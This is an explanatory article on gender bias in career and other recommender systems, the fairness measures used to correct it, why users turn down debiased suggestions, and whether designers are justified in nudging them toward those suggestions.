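# Nudging users toward accepting debiased AI recommendations: design options and evidence

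## Debiased recommendations and nudges: the basic ideas

A recommender system is software that predicts which of many options a person will want and shows the most likely few in order. Shops and streaming services use recommenders to suggest products and songs, but they can also suggest a course of study. For example, a recommender might suggest nursing to a female student based on the books, films and hobbies she likes, but mechanical engineering to a male student with nearly the same tastes.

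Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, built a career recommender from the Facebook likes and declared majors of 16,619 people and tested two versions on 202 students at an American university. One version learned its suggestions for each gender from that gender's past choices. It suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, and nursing was among its most common suggestions to women. The researchers corrected the other version for gender, and it suggested computer science to men and women at nearly the same rate (4.8% and 4.1%). These percentages rest on few cases, since the study produced only 606 suggestions in total. The contrast is also partly due to the design, because a system with separate models for women and men will stereotype more than most. Students on average still preferred the uncorrected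 version, and Wang and colleagues concluded that designers may have to "nudge" people toward the corrected one.

In this example, gender is a protected attribute, meaning a trait for which the law restricts unequal treatment or people consider such treatment wrong. Here, a recommender is biased when its output differs systematically between groups in ways that relevant facts about their members do not explain. Debiasing alters the system to reduce a measured disparity of this kind, and a debiased recommendation is the altered system's output.

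### Gendered advice from current language models

People now also ask career questions of large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) audits the advice such models give on negotiating a job offer. In this kind of audit, researchers send a model the same request many times, changing only the signal of gender, and compare the answers.

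Born and colleagues ran two studies. The exploratory one used 6,000 open-ended questions in which the user claimed to be a woman or a man, aged 35 or 45, in one of three management occupations. Salary targets were $2,408 higher on average for men. For the second study, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses (fixed them in advance) and sent 80,000 queries to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, and because it varied so much, the researchers warn against relying on the pooled figure of $5,820.

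The models also prioritized negotiable terms differently for women and men. When asked to rank 25 terms, they ranked remote or hybrid work (an odds ratio of 2.32, where 1 means no difference) and parental leave (2.26) higher for women, and stock options (0.61) and relocation assistance (0.63) lower. The differences were significant for every term except wellness programs. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults to rate how strongly they associated each term with a traditional caregiver or breadwinner. These ratings correlated closely with the models' priorities, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in absolute value.

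Born and colleagues argue that even if the models accurately predict what women and men want on average, their advice is statistical discrimination because it applies a group average to a person whose prompt contained nothing about family or preferences. Users are also unlikely to notice the difference in advice. An employer can compare the terms it offers to men and women, but a woman asking for advice never sees what the same model would have told a man, and each suggestion looks reasonable by itself.

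The audit covered professionals in the United States, used stereotypically White names, and did not test whether anyone followed the advice. The evidence for students comes from smaller models. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) queried three open models of 7–8 billion parameters with 360 simulated profiles. The models steered men toward engineering and women toward social policy, and still gave women many social-policy suggestions when the prompt stated a strong engineering background. The pattern varies by occupation. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), an open model completing a sentence about a new graduate's ambitions produced "nurse" and "teacher" for female names, but its preference for "lawyer" was nearly even between male and female names.

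### How a recommender learns bias, and where to correct it

Nobody has to write a rule about gender for any of this to happen. As De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, explain, a common design gives every user *u* and every item *i* a list of numbers, *p* and *q*, and scores the match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

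The system recommends the items with the highest scores. It describes each person with numbers learned from records of what people clicked, bought or chose, so people with similar histories get similar numbers. If most women in the records went into nursing, the system gives nursing a high score for a newcomer whose likes resemble theirs.

Deleting the gender column does not remove gender bias from recommendations. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point to redundant encodings, which are other features from which a system can work out the protected attribute. A long list of likes contains many such features.

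The records partly reflect what the recommender chose to show. Users can only choose from what they see, they look mostly at the top of the list, and their choices become the next round of training data. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how this feedback loop compounds small distortions. One result is popularity bias, where items that became popular early crowd out the rest. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation in which the loop generally affected users in the minority group more strongly.

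A designer can step in at three points, which *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) sets out under their usual names:

- **The data (pre-processing).** The designer changes the training records, for example by rebalancing them, before the model learns anything.
- **The model (in-processing).** The designer changes the training itself, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the error that the model tries to minimise.
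- **The output list (post-processing).** The designer leaves the model alone and adjusts what comes out of it, usually by reordering a long initial list.

Wang and colleagues worked inside the model, between its two stages. They averaged the numbers of all female users, did the same for male users, and took the difference as a "gender direction" *v*, scaled to length one. Then they removed from each user whatever lay along that direction:

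p′ = p − (p · v) v

Suppose a model represents each user with only two numbers, and the first captures gender. Debiasing would move a user at (3, 4) to (0, 4), keeping all the information in the second number.

The word "debiased" can mislead, because a correction may remove only a little of the bias. Wang and colleagues measured unfairness as the average gap between the scores that women and men received across majors, and their correction lowered it by about 2%, from 1.1445 to 1.1188. A correction may also stop working over time. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, reports that some methods succeed at first and fail later in simulations with many rounds of retraining. User acceptance matters for technical as well as social reasons. If users keep passing over the corrected suggestions, their refusals enter the records, and a system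 that retrains on those records can learn the old pattern again.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

To say that a correction worked, one needs a measure, and there are dozens. Two of them carry most of the discussion. Demographic parity requires that each group receive a given recommendation at the same rate. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal rates only among the people for whom the recommendation would be right. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for "recommended", Y = 1 for "suited" and A for the group:

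- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose 100 women and 100 men consult an adviser about engineering, and that 20 of the women and 40 of the men are suited to it. Here are two invented advisers:

| | Women (20 of 100 suited) | Men (40 of 100 suited) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser A recommends engineering to | 16, all suited | 32, all suited |
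| Share of the whole group | 16% | 32% |
| Share of the suited | 80% | 80% |
| Adviser B recommends engineering to | 24, of whom 20 suited | 24, all suited |
| Share of the whole group | 24% | 24% |
| Share of the suited | 100% | 60% |

Adviser A satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity, while Adviser B does the reverse. To achieve parity, Adviser B recommends a field to four women who are not suited to it and fails to recommend it to 16 men who are. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on similar grounds, because even a perfect predictor would violate it whenever suitability differs between groups.

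Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because someone must decide who counts as suited. In Wang and colleagues' data, the only record of fit is a person's declared major. If stereotypes had already kept capable women out of engineering, the figure of 20 in the table is too low, and an adviser that meets equal opportunity on those data perpetuates that exclusion. Demographic parity does not depend on a record of fit, but it can be met in unhelpful ways. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a language model with a neutral prompt wrote career essays that gave stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of the women and the same share of the men, and stereotypically female ones to almost nobody. The choice of measure is morally and legally disputed.

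### Nudges, mandates and incentives

Choice architecture is how options are presented to a person, including their order, the default, the type size and what appears on the first screen. A nudge is a feature of that presentation that shifts choices in a predictable direction. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in 2008 with the conditions that a nudge forbids no option and does not significantly change anyone's economic incentives. *Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) examines both conditions in detail.

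Requiring every student to take an engineering course would be a mandate, and a university scholarship for women who choose engineering would be an incentive. Moving engineering from ninth place to second in the adviser's list is a nudge, because students can still choose nursing and it is no more expensive than before. In McKinsey's 2021 interview *Much anew about ‘nudging’*, Sunstein likewise excludes taxes, subsidies, mandates and bans, but counts a warning sign on a beach as a nudge.

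On this definition, the uncorrected list was already a nudge. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, observe that no interface presents options neutrally, since something has to come first, and that a recommender influences its users both by ranking items and by leaving most of them out. A designer who reorders the list therefore replaces one influence with another. But Jesse and Jannach note that a system that filters options out entirely may violate the freedom of choice that a nudge must preserve. If so, an adviser that silently deleted nursing from women's results would no longer be nudging them.

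Jesse and Jannach collected 87 nudging mechanisms and sorted them into four families. About half change the information that people see, for instance by rewording it or making it stand out. Another 23 change how the decision is structured, through the order of options, the defaults or the effort required. Eleven use social and emotional influences, such as showing what other people chose, and eight help people carry out their own intentions, for example with reminders.

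Explanation and persuasion both overlap with nudging. An explanation tells the user why the system recommended an item. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) lists seven goals an explanation can serve: transparency, persuasiveness, trust, letting users correct their profile, better choices, faster choices and satisfaction. An explanation can therefore make a system transparent without changing any choices. Persuasion tries to change attitudes or behaviour through communication, without coercion or deception. "We suggest engineering because you like robotics and puzzles" is an explanation, while "Women like you thrive in engineering" is an attempt to persuade. Halimeh and colleagues would also accept the second message as a nudge, since they, like Jesse and Jannach, draw no firm line between persuasion and nudging.

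Mongin and Cozic add that people also use "nudge" in a narrower sense, for an intervention that protects choosers from their own reasoning errors. Much of the general case for nudging rests on this sense, but it only sometimes fits debiased recommendations. Sunstein notes a growing number of nudges that protect third parties, such as automatic enrolment in clean-energy programmes in Switzerland. Whether accepting a debiased recommendation benefits the person being nudged depends on who is choosing and for whom.

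### Who gains and who bears the cost

Acceptance means that a user adopts a recommendation or, in many studies, merely says that they would. Its consequences fall differently in three situations.

An advised user, like the student picking a major, chooses for herself and receives most of the benefit and harm from her choice. A debiased recommendation can show her options that a stereotype would have hidden, but if she follows it, she may spend years on something that suits her badly. Even a field that suits her well may be one where she is in a small minority. Wang and colleagues point out that someone without any prejudice may keep to a conventional career because she expects discrimination in an unconventional one. Refusing a recommendation for that reason is hard to call a mistake.

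A decision-maker uses the recommendation to decide about someone else. If a hiring manager overrides a fairer shortlist, the applicants it would have helped lose out and will probably never find out. If the manager accepts it, some applicants gain a place and others lose one. Hardt and colleagues argue that their measure shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data.

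It is not always obvious which group a correction will favour. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave GPT-4-generation models identical résumés under different names and pronouns. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire the women, but most of them recommended paying women less. Equalising both the hiring and pay advice would therefore give women fewer offers but higher salaries.

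In the remaining situation, consumers' choices affect who gets seen, as when listeners' song choices together determine which artists find an audience. Here a fairer list mainly benefits artists or sellers with little exposure, while the listener may get songs she likes somewhat less and the platform may lose or gain business. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, estimated this trade-off in an offline simulation on three datasets. With one recommendation per consumer, guaranteeing every producer a minimum of exposure had almost no effect on consumer utility, because producers could get that exposure from consumers who already liked them. For example, if 1,000 listeners get one song each and there are only ten artists, each artist can reach 100 listeners who rank that artist at or near the top. With ten recommendations per consumer, there was no longer enough room to match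 them this well, and full enforcement lowered consumer utility by 15–25%. Milder guarantees sometimes improved the simulated business results because they moved exposure away from producers who already had plenty.

In that simulation, "utility" is the relevance predicted by an upstream recommender, and no listeners were involved. De Pasquale and colleagues note that models trained on past behaviour can underestimate creators they seldom recommended, so part of the estimated loss may come from the bias that the correction is meant to remove. Measuring that part would require a test with real listeners.

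## Finding out why users turn down the fairer recommendation

A student may decline a debiased recommendation because she is following a stereotype, because she settled on her major two years ago, or because the recommendation is poor. A nudge makes sense in only some of these cases, so a designer has to know the cause before choosing a remedy. The cause can be hard to identify, as in the career experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose results fit several explanations. They reported the experiment in a 2021 preprint, a conference paper, *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* (2022), and a journal article, *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023). The experiment's main results are the same in all three, but the offline scores and some of the analyses differ.

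### Three differences between the two recommenders

Both recommenders worked in two stages. A neural network learned from 3.5 million Facebook likes, without seeing anyone's gender, and assigned each user 100 numbers. A logistic regression then turned those numbers into a score for each of 1,380 majors. The researchers trained the regression separately on women and men for the uncorrected recommender, which they call gender-aware. For the debiased one, they removed the gender direction from each user's numbers and then trained the regression on everyone.

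In symbols, with f₁, f₂ and so on for the female users' lists and m₁, m₂ and so on for the male users', that direction is *v*:

v_female = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n) / n

v_male = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k) / k

v = (v_female − v_male) / ‖v_female − v_male‖

The correction is p′ = p − (p · v) v, as before. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the average woman is at (2, 5) and the average man is at (−1, 1). The difference is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). For a user at (5, 0), p · v is 3, and the correction changes both of her numbers, moving her to (3.2, −2.4). If women and men in the data also differ in real interests unrelated to a stereotype, those differences lie along the same direction, so the correction removes them too.

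The remaining difference is in how the two recommenders treat popular majors. A logistic regression scores major *m* as w_m · p + b_m, where the intercept b_m raises the scores of common majors relative to rare ones. To reduce popularity bias, Wang and colleagues dropped the intercepts from the debiased recommender but not from the gender-aware one. Their journal article lists the training data and the projection as the only differences between the two systems, although its description of the method includes the dropped intercepts. The students therefore compared two systems that differed in three ways, and the debiased one may have suggested less popular majors as well as less gendered ones.

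### Accuracy near chance

Before the student study, the researchers tested how well each recommender could predict the majors that Facebook users had declared. They measured accuracy with NDCG@K. Because each user has only one right answer, the recommender scores 1/log₂(r + 1) if the declared major is at rank *r* in the top *K*, and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. A recommender that ranked the 1,380 majors at random would therefore average (1 + 0.63 + 0.5)/1,380, or about 0.0015, for its top three.

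| | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-aware, 2022 | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 1.1445 |
| Debiased, 2022 | 0.0050 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 1.1188 |
| Gender-aware, 2023 | 0.0016 | 0.0041 | 0.0065 | 1.4524 |
| Debiased, 2023 | 0.0024 | 0.0057 | 0.0089 | 1.1888 |
| Random order (calculated) | 0.0015 | 0.0033 | 0.0051 | – |

The 2023 figures deserve more weight because they are averages over 25 random splits of the data. In these figures, debiasing reduced unfairness by 18%, against 2% in the earlier versions. The gender-aware recommender's top three recommendations were about as accurate as chance, and the debiased recommender's were slightly better. Wang and colleagues describe this as "fairness for free", since the correction did not reduce accuracy, but there was little accuracy to lose. The scores partly reflect untidy data, since users declared their own majors,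 one of them "Defense Against the Dark Arts". The measure also counts a closely related major as a miss.

There is better evidence on how much the projection reduces accuracy. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, tested it on a similar Facebook dataset with 169 majors. Four of them also worked on the career study, and they write that their earlier method "substantially degrades the accuracy of recommendations". The task was to rank a user's true major against 100 majors drawn at random. The projection method placed it in the top ten for 41.9% of users, compared with 55.9% for the best uncorrected model. The disparity between women and men was also higher than with that model (0.407 against 0.376, where 0 means equal rates). Their new method keeps the projection but adds a penalty for unequal rates during training. It reached 55.1% with a disparity of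 0.302, so a fairer recommender need not be much less accurate.

The students in the career study probably got worse suggestions than the Facebook users would have. They were not in the training data, and many did not use Facebook. The researchers grouped some 140,000 items into 100 topics, picked 48 well-known ones, asked the students how much they liked those, and based each recommendation on these 48 answers.

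### What the students answered

The 202 participants were students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, who took part online for five to ten minutes and entered a raffle for $50 gift cards. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the recommenders, except for the five who were non-binary or did not state a gender, who all got the debiased one. Each student received three majors and stated whether they would consider each one as a future career, and whether they thought of it as male-dominated or female-dominated. A "yes" scored 1, "I don't know" 0.5 and "no" 0. Students did not have to enrol in a major, so their willingness to consider one is only a stated preference.

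Mean acceptance was 0.279 for the debiased recommender and 0.372 for the gender-aware one (p < 0.01). On five-point scales, the students also gave the debiased system lower ratings for whether they would use such a system again (3.20 against 3.47) and whether they would recommend it to friends (3.27 against 3.52). Neither of these two differences was significant at the 5% level (p < 0.095 and p < 0.093).

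Wang and colleagues then grouped the suggestions by how the student saw the field:

| Perceived dominant gender of the field | Mean acceptance |
|---|---|
| The other gender | 0.23 |
| Don't know, or student non-binary or undisclosed | 0.342 |
| The student's own gender | 0.364 |

The pattern came almost entirely from the men. Their acceptance rate was 0.145 for fields they saw as female-dominated and 0.467 for fields they saw as male-dominated, while women accepted both kinds at similar rates. The researchers suggest that the higher pay and status of many male-dominated careers offset women's reluctance.

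Very few students admitted to bias. Only 5.5% disagreed that gender stereotypes in career selection are undesirable, and only 2% agreed that they would avoid a career dominated by the other gender. Answers to the second, more personal question predicted acceptance (p < 0.05), but answers to the first did not. Wang and colleagues conclude that students' own biases, possibly unconscious, help explain why they preferred the gender-aware recommender.

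### How much of the gap can bias explain?

The study's figures leave most of the gap unexplained. Suggestions that conflicted with the student's gender made up 25% of the debiased recommender's output and 15% of the gender-aware one's. If such a suggestion scores 0.23 and any other about 0.35, the extra ten percentage points lower the average by about 0.012, an eighth of the 0.093 gap. Even if every extra conflicting suggestion went to a man and replaced one that matched his gender, the loss would be about 0.032, a third of the gap. The students must also have accepted fewer of the debiased system's other suggestions. If conflicting suggestions scored 0.23 under both systems, the rest averaged roughly 0.30 for the debiased recommender and 0.40 for the gender-aware one.

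The grouping also may not measure bias. The researchers treat perceived match as a form of implicit bias, but a man who says nursing is female-dominated is correct. If he then turns down nursing, the reason might be a stereotype, the pay, or a lack of interest in medicine. The researchers did not vary how students saw a field, so anything correlated with a field's gender balance could produce the same pattern.

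The difference between the two systems may also be less statistically significant than reported. Wang and colleagues compared them with a t-test, which assumes independent observations, but do not say whether it treated the 202 students or the 606 suggestions as observations. A student's three answers are not independent, since someone who does not want to change majors will tend to say no each time. If the test used all 606 answers and each student's answers correlate at *r*, the standard error should be multiplied by √(1 + 2r). If the p-value was just below 0.01, a correlation of 0.3 would raise it to about 0.04, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 0.07.

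The analysis of perceived match is more vulnerable to this problem. The researchers had to analyze individual suggestions, because one student can perceive each of three majors differently, and they mention no term for the student in the model. The resulting p-value was just below 0.05. The evidence for a difference between men and women is stronger (p < 0.005), although it comes from the same kind of model.

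The correction may also have changed men's suggestions more than women's. About 60% of the Facebook users were women, so a model trained on everybody leans toward women's choices. In Islam and colleagues' lists of the ten majors their fair model suggested most often to each gender, eight are the same, including psychology, English literature and nursing. Computer science, which an uncorrected model often suggested to men, is on neither list. If the career study's recommender behaved similarly, the correction switched men from suggestions based on men's choices to suggestions based mostly on women's. Wang and colleagues do not break down acceptance by both system and gender, so it is unclear whether men account for most of the gap.

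### Popular and familiar suggestions

The missing intercepts may matter more than the gender correction. The researchers dropped them, citing Steck's *Item Popularity and Recommendation Accuracy* (2011), which found, partly from a user study, that users appreciate at most a small tilt toward less popular items.

In *Item Familiarity Effects in User-Centric Evaluations of Recommender Systems*, Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac (2015) found a result close to the career one, without any fairness correction. They gave 96 online workers film recommendations from one of five algorithms, about 20 people per algorithm. Participants judged that a list of popular films, identical for everyone, matched their tastes best. The algorithm that had predicted ratings most accurately offline did worse. Participants already knew about 94% of the films from the two algorithms that favoured popular titles, but only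 about half of those from the most accurate one. Jannach and colleagues conclude that familiarity can distort any study in which people judge unfamiliar items from a description. The students who judged majors from little more than a name were in a similar position.

However, people do not always mind unfamiliar suggestions. Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, gave 40 Spotify users three playlists of 25 songs each and asked them to pick five songs from each. One playlist came from a standard algorithm and included none of the least-played songs. Another was reordered to give little-known songs more exposure, and 81% of its songs were from the least-played group. Listeners noticed that they knew fewer songs on the reordered playlist, but the study found no significant difference in satisfaction. Familiarity made a playlist seem better,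 but it also reduced the sense of discovery, which contributed even more to satisfaction.

Forty people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of satisfaction, and none of them had mainstream tastes. The setting was also favourable, because Ungruh and colleagues asked listeners to explore, and listeners can judge an unknown song from a preview. Students can't sample a major that quickly, and a poor choice has more serious consequences. A designer who wants students to consider unfamiliar fields might therefore offer a similar preview, such as a recorded first lecture.

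### Students who had already chosen

Only the 2021 preprint reports that the best predictor of acceptance the researchers tested was whether the student was still open to changing majors. Most students (82%) were not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that this limited the study's statistical power, and suggest recruiting high-school students instead.

Settled students lower the acceptance of both recommenders, but they could still contribute to the gap between them. A settled student may well accept a suggestion of the major she is already taking, and a system that suggests what is typical for the student's gender, and favours common majors, might suggest that major more often. Part of what the study counted as acceptance would then be students recognising their own major. The questionnaire did not include a question about the student's current major, so we cannot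 tell from the data whether this happened. A later study could easily add that question and leave those suggestions out of the analysis.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

Designers can distinguish between the rival causes by running comparisons whose results would differ depending on the cause. The useful comparisons either keep the suggested major the same and change one thing about how users see it, or keep the presentation the same and change one part of the algorithm.

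| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | Corrected suggestions against majors picked at random, and against a more accurate corrected model | A better model, or more questions about the user's interests |
| Unfamiliarity | The same major with and without a short account of its courses and jobs | Descriptions and previews, or a milder popularity correction |
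| Stereotype | The same major, shown with women or with men who work in the field | Role models and less gendered presentation |
| Expected discrimination | The same major with and without sound evidence on how the field treats people of the user's gender | Better conditions, mentors, honest information |
| Distrust of the system | The same list, presented as coming from the recommender or from a human counsellor | Explanation and user control |
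| A choice already made | Corrected and uncorrected lists, assigned at random among undecided and among decided students | Earlier advice, or suggestions for a minor or a single course |

Poor fit is the first explanation to test because it affects how the other results should be interpreted. If students accept random majors as often as they accept the corrected suggestions, their refusals are weak evidence of their attitudes, and nudging them would only lead more people into unsuitable fields.

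*Breaking Gender Barriers* (Delfino, 2024) examined stereotypes in a field experiment that measured real job applications. The experiment varied the recruitment messages of the UK's national programme for social workers, a mostly female occupation. Each message showed a photograph of either a male or a female worker and gave either a higher or a lower figure for the share of past workers who had received high evaluations. Delfino designed the two changes to separate the perceived gender balance of the job from the rewards that applicants expect for being good at it. The male photograph had no effect on men's applications. The lower figure encouraged men to apply, and the employer was able to hire and keep more talented men.

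This affects how to interpret men's refusals in the career study, which closely followed the perceived gender of the field. In Delfino's experiment, showing a man in the photograph did not influence men, but information about the work did. A single photograph is a weak signal of who works in a field, and the experiment covers one occupation in one country. Still, a designer who assumes that men need to see male nurses should test showing them against giving plain information about what the job rewards.

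Expected discrimination is harder to reconcile with the career study. Wang and colleagues name it as a possible reason for avoiding a field dominated by the other gender, but the women in their sample showed no such avoidance. Lepage, Li and Zafar (2025), in *Anticipated Discrimination and Major Choice*, found the opposite in transcripts from a large Midwestern university, where women were less likely to study science, technology, business or economics. Those who did were unusually able and earned higher grades than men of equal ability, as one would expect if women thought they needed stronger credentials. In a student survey, women anticipated discrimination in these fields in both pay and working conditions. These expectations helped explain the courses women took and the majors they intended to choose, but not men's choices. This evidence includes courses students actually took, so it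 should count for more than about 100 women's answers to a hypothetical question.

A designer could test for this cause without asking users about discrimination directly. Ugalde (2026) found that women expect stricter hiring standards than men do. In an experiment with hypothetical choices, women were also more sensitive to grades, and beliefs about discrimination explained a substantial share of that difference. If the same beliefs cause refusals, women's acceptance of a male-dominated major should depend heavily on the grades they expect to get in it. If it does, reassuring messages are a poor remedy unless they are true, because a user who accepts the recommendation is harmed if her expectation was correct.

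Users who are unfamiliar with an option may have a wrong idea of it rather than no idea at all. Conlon and Patel (2023), in *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, found that American first-year students greatly exaggerate how often a major leads to its most distinctive job, such as psychology to counselling or journalism to reporting. In a field experiment, correcting these beliefs changed which majors students intended to take, but the effect on the courses they enrolled in was less clear. The career study suggested majors but asked about careers, so a student who turned down history may have objected to becoming a historian rather than to studying history.

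Distrust is an unlikely explanation for the gap in the career study, because the published procedure does not mention telling students that anyone had corrected their recommender. It could still have lowered acceptance of both systems. Distrust may matter more once a designer announces the correction, so it is worth testing again then. The researchers later surveyed 20 of the students about ways to make such suggestions more acceptable, but did not ask why anyone had refused them.

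One study could combine several of these comparisons. A designer could train four versions of the recommender on the same data from both genders: with and without the gender projection, and with and without the intercepts. Each undecided student would see a mixed list of suggestions from all four, plus a few random majors and a few that are popular with everyone. Before accepting or refusing any, students would mark the ones they already knew something about. The analysis would include a term for each student, so that three refusals from one person do not count as independent evidence. If acceptance fell only where the intercepts were missing, students would be objecting to obscure majors, and restoring the intercepts would solve the problem without persuading anyone. If acceptance fell with the projection even among familiar majors that suited the student's interests, the case for a stereotype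 or expected discrimination would be much stronger than it is now.

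## Deciding whether steering users is justified and lawful

Suppose the comparisons in the previous section show that a corrected recommender gives sound suggestions but users still pass them over. The designer could accept the refusals, return to the uncorrected list, let users choose between the two lists, or push users toward the corrected suggestions. The designer has to decide whether any push is justified before asking which kind works best.

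### The case for steering

Any order in which a list is presented influences what people choose, so a designer who keeps the uncorrected order is steering users too. Wanting people to choose for themselves is therefore not a reason to prefer the uncorrected order.

The uncorrected list also recommends choices that earlier students made while facing barriers and stereotypes. A student cannot compare her list with a man's, so her preference for her own list is weak evidence of what she would choose if she knew all her options.

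The case for steering users is stronger when they are deciding about someone else. People object to nudges mainly because nudges interfere with a person's judgment about her own life, and a hiring manager can't claim that authority over an applicant's life. If a manager turns down capable women, steering the manager protects applicants who have no say in the decision.

The argument that all layouts steer users supports replacing the uncorrected order with the corrected one, since the designer must pick some order. But adding pressure that neither list had, such as an "Are you sure?" message whenever a woman declines engineering, needs a separate justification.

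### The case against steering

Whoever corrects a recommender has to pick a fairness measure, and reasonable people disagree about which is right. A user who thinks only suitability should count has a good reason to refuse suggestions made to equalise rates between groups. Nudging her to accept them anyway uses interface design to settle a moral dispute, and some users will call it manipulation.

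Users also have information that the system lacks. The career recommender had 48 answers about a student's tastes, while the student knew her grades, her finances and which subjects had bored her. Because the system has so little information about her, her refusal may be the best available evidence that the suggestion is poor. However, she knows her own interests better than she knows the options. A designer can correct mistaken ideas about majors, like those Conlon and Patel found, without pushing anyone.

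The objection I find hardest to answer concerns who pays.

Society may benefit if more women become engineers, but the woman who follows the nudge is the one harmed if she faces the discrimination that women in the survey by Lepage and colleagues expected. A nudge for a social aim is easier to defend when it can do the nudged person little harm and she can reverse her choice, as when it recommends a song or a single introductory course.

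### Unequal rates that people consider fair

Groups can differ on a fairness measure even when a system applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose an adviser recommends engineering to every student with at least a 50% chance of doing well in it. Half of the men have a 90% chance, half of the women have a 60% chance, and everyone else has a 10% chance. The adviser recommends engineering to half of each group, but 90% of the recommended men do well, compared with 60% of the recommended women. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality because the gap comes from people well above the cut-off, or margin.

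Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people accept such gaps. They asked 85 participants to imagine a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each of the 28 questions could include two facts: how accurate a model was when trained on one race alone, and how much training data each race had. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7. In one example, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and the options were:

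- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system that was also equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it significantly higher than the middle compromise, but the evidence that they rated it higher than the system with high accuracy for both races was weaker (p < 0.1 in three of four comparisons).

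Participants' preferences also depended on the likely cause of the gap. When the race with the more accurate model also had 3 or 20 times as much data, the three options no longer differed significantly. When that race had less data, so that a shortage of data for the other race could not explain the gap, participants more clearly favoured keeping the gap.

Part of this result is puzzling because a system with 88% for both races does not seem less fair than one with 88% and 78%. It detects more cancer in one group and no less in the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged each option against the figures they saw first. Some participants may also have doubted that the better system was possible.

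The sample is not typical of the public either. The researchers recruited through a computing department, graduate dormitories and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint. The researchers excluded another 109 people who finished the survey but rushed, answered inconsistently or gave nearly the same score throughout. Excluding people for giving similar scores may have removed those who saw no difference in fairness between the options.

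The study also concerned equal accuracy, so it cannot show whether students would object to a list that suggests computer science to women and men at equal rates. It still gives designers a reason not to assume that users will consider equal rates fair. A designer who wants to steer people toward equal rates should first find out why the rates differ, because a gap caused by missing data or past exclusion is easier to condemn than one caused by different interests.

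### Evidence that would decide a particular case

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that a designer can investigate, such as whether users still refuse recommendations once they are well informed. If students turn down engineering as often after reading an accurate account of it or trying a course in it, they probably know their own interests. If many change their minds, the earlier refusals reflected a lack of information.

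Another is how often the recommendation is right and what a mistake costs. Say that a suitable major brings a student a benefit *b* and an unsuitable one costs her *c*. In the earlier example, the adviser that achieved demographic parity recommended engineering to 20 suited women and four unsuited ones. If all 24 accept, the total effect on them is:

20b − 4c

The result is positive as long as the loss from a wrong choice is less than five times the gain from a right one. A trial course would almost certainly meet that condition, but a four-year degree might not. The calculation excludes benefits to other people, which a designer should list separately to show how much of the case depends on them.

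It also helps to tell users about the nudge and its purpose, then ask whether they are content with it. Their approval would not prove that the nudge is right, but widespread objections would undermine the claim that it serves them.

The evidence so far from the career study supports using the corrected list but not pushing students to accept it. Accuracy was so close to chance that a successful push would mostly have moved students toward majors that did not suit them.

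### How higher acceptance can mean worse decisions

Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong in the particular case. A nudge can increase it even if most recommendations are right. In an invented example, a hiring tool recommends 100 applicants for interview, of whom 80 can do the job and 20 cannot. A manager reviews each recommendation. She decides correctly if she interviews a capable applicant or turns down an unsuitable one.

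| | Before the nudge | After the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants accepted (of 80) | 68 | 74 |
| Unsuitable applicants accepted (of 20) | 5 | 18 |
| Recommendations accepted | 73 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 15 = 83 | 74 + 2 = 76 |

After the nudge, acceptance rises from 73 to 92, and the manager's correct decisions fall from 83 to 76. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 80 correct decisions, so her review improved on the tool before the nudge but makes the results worse after it.

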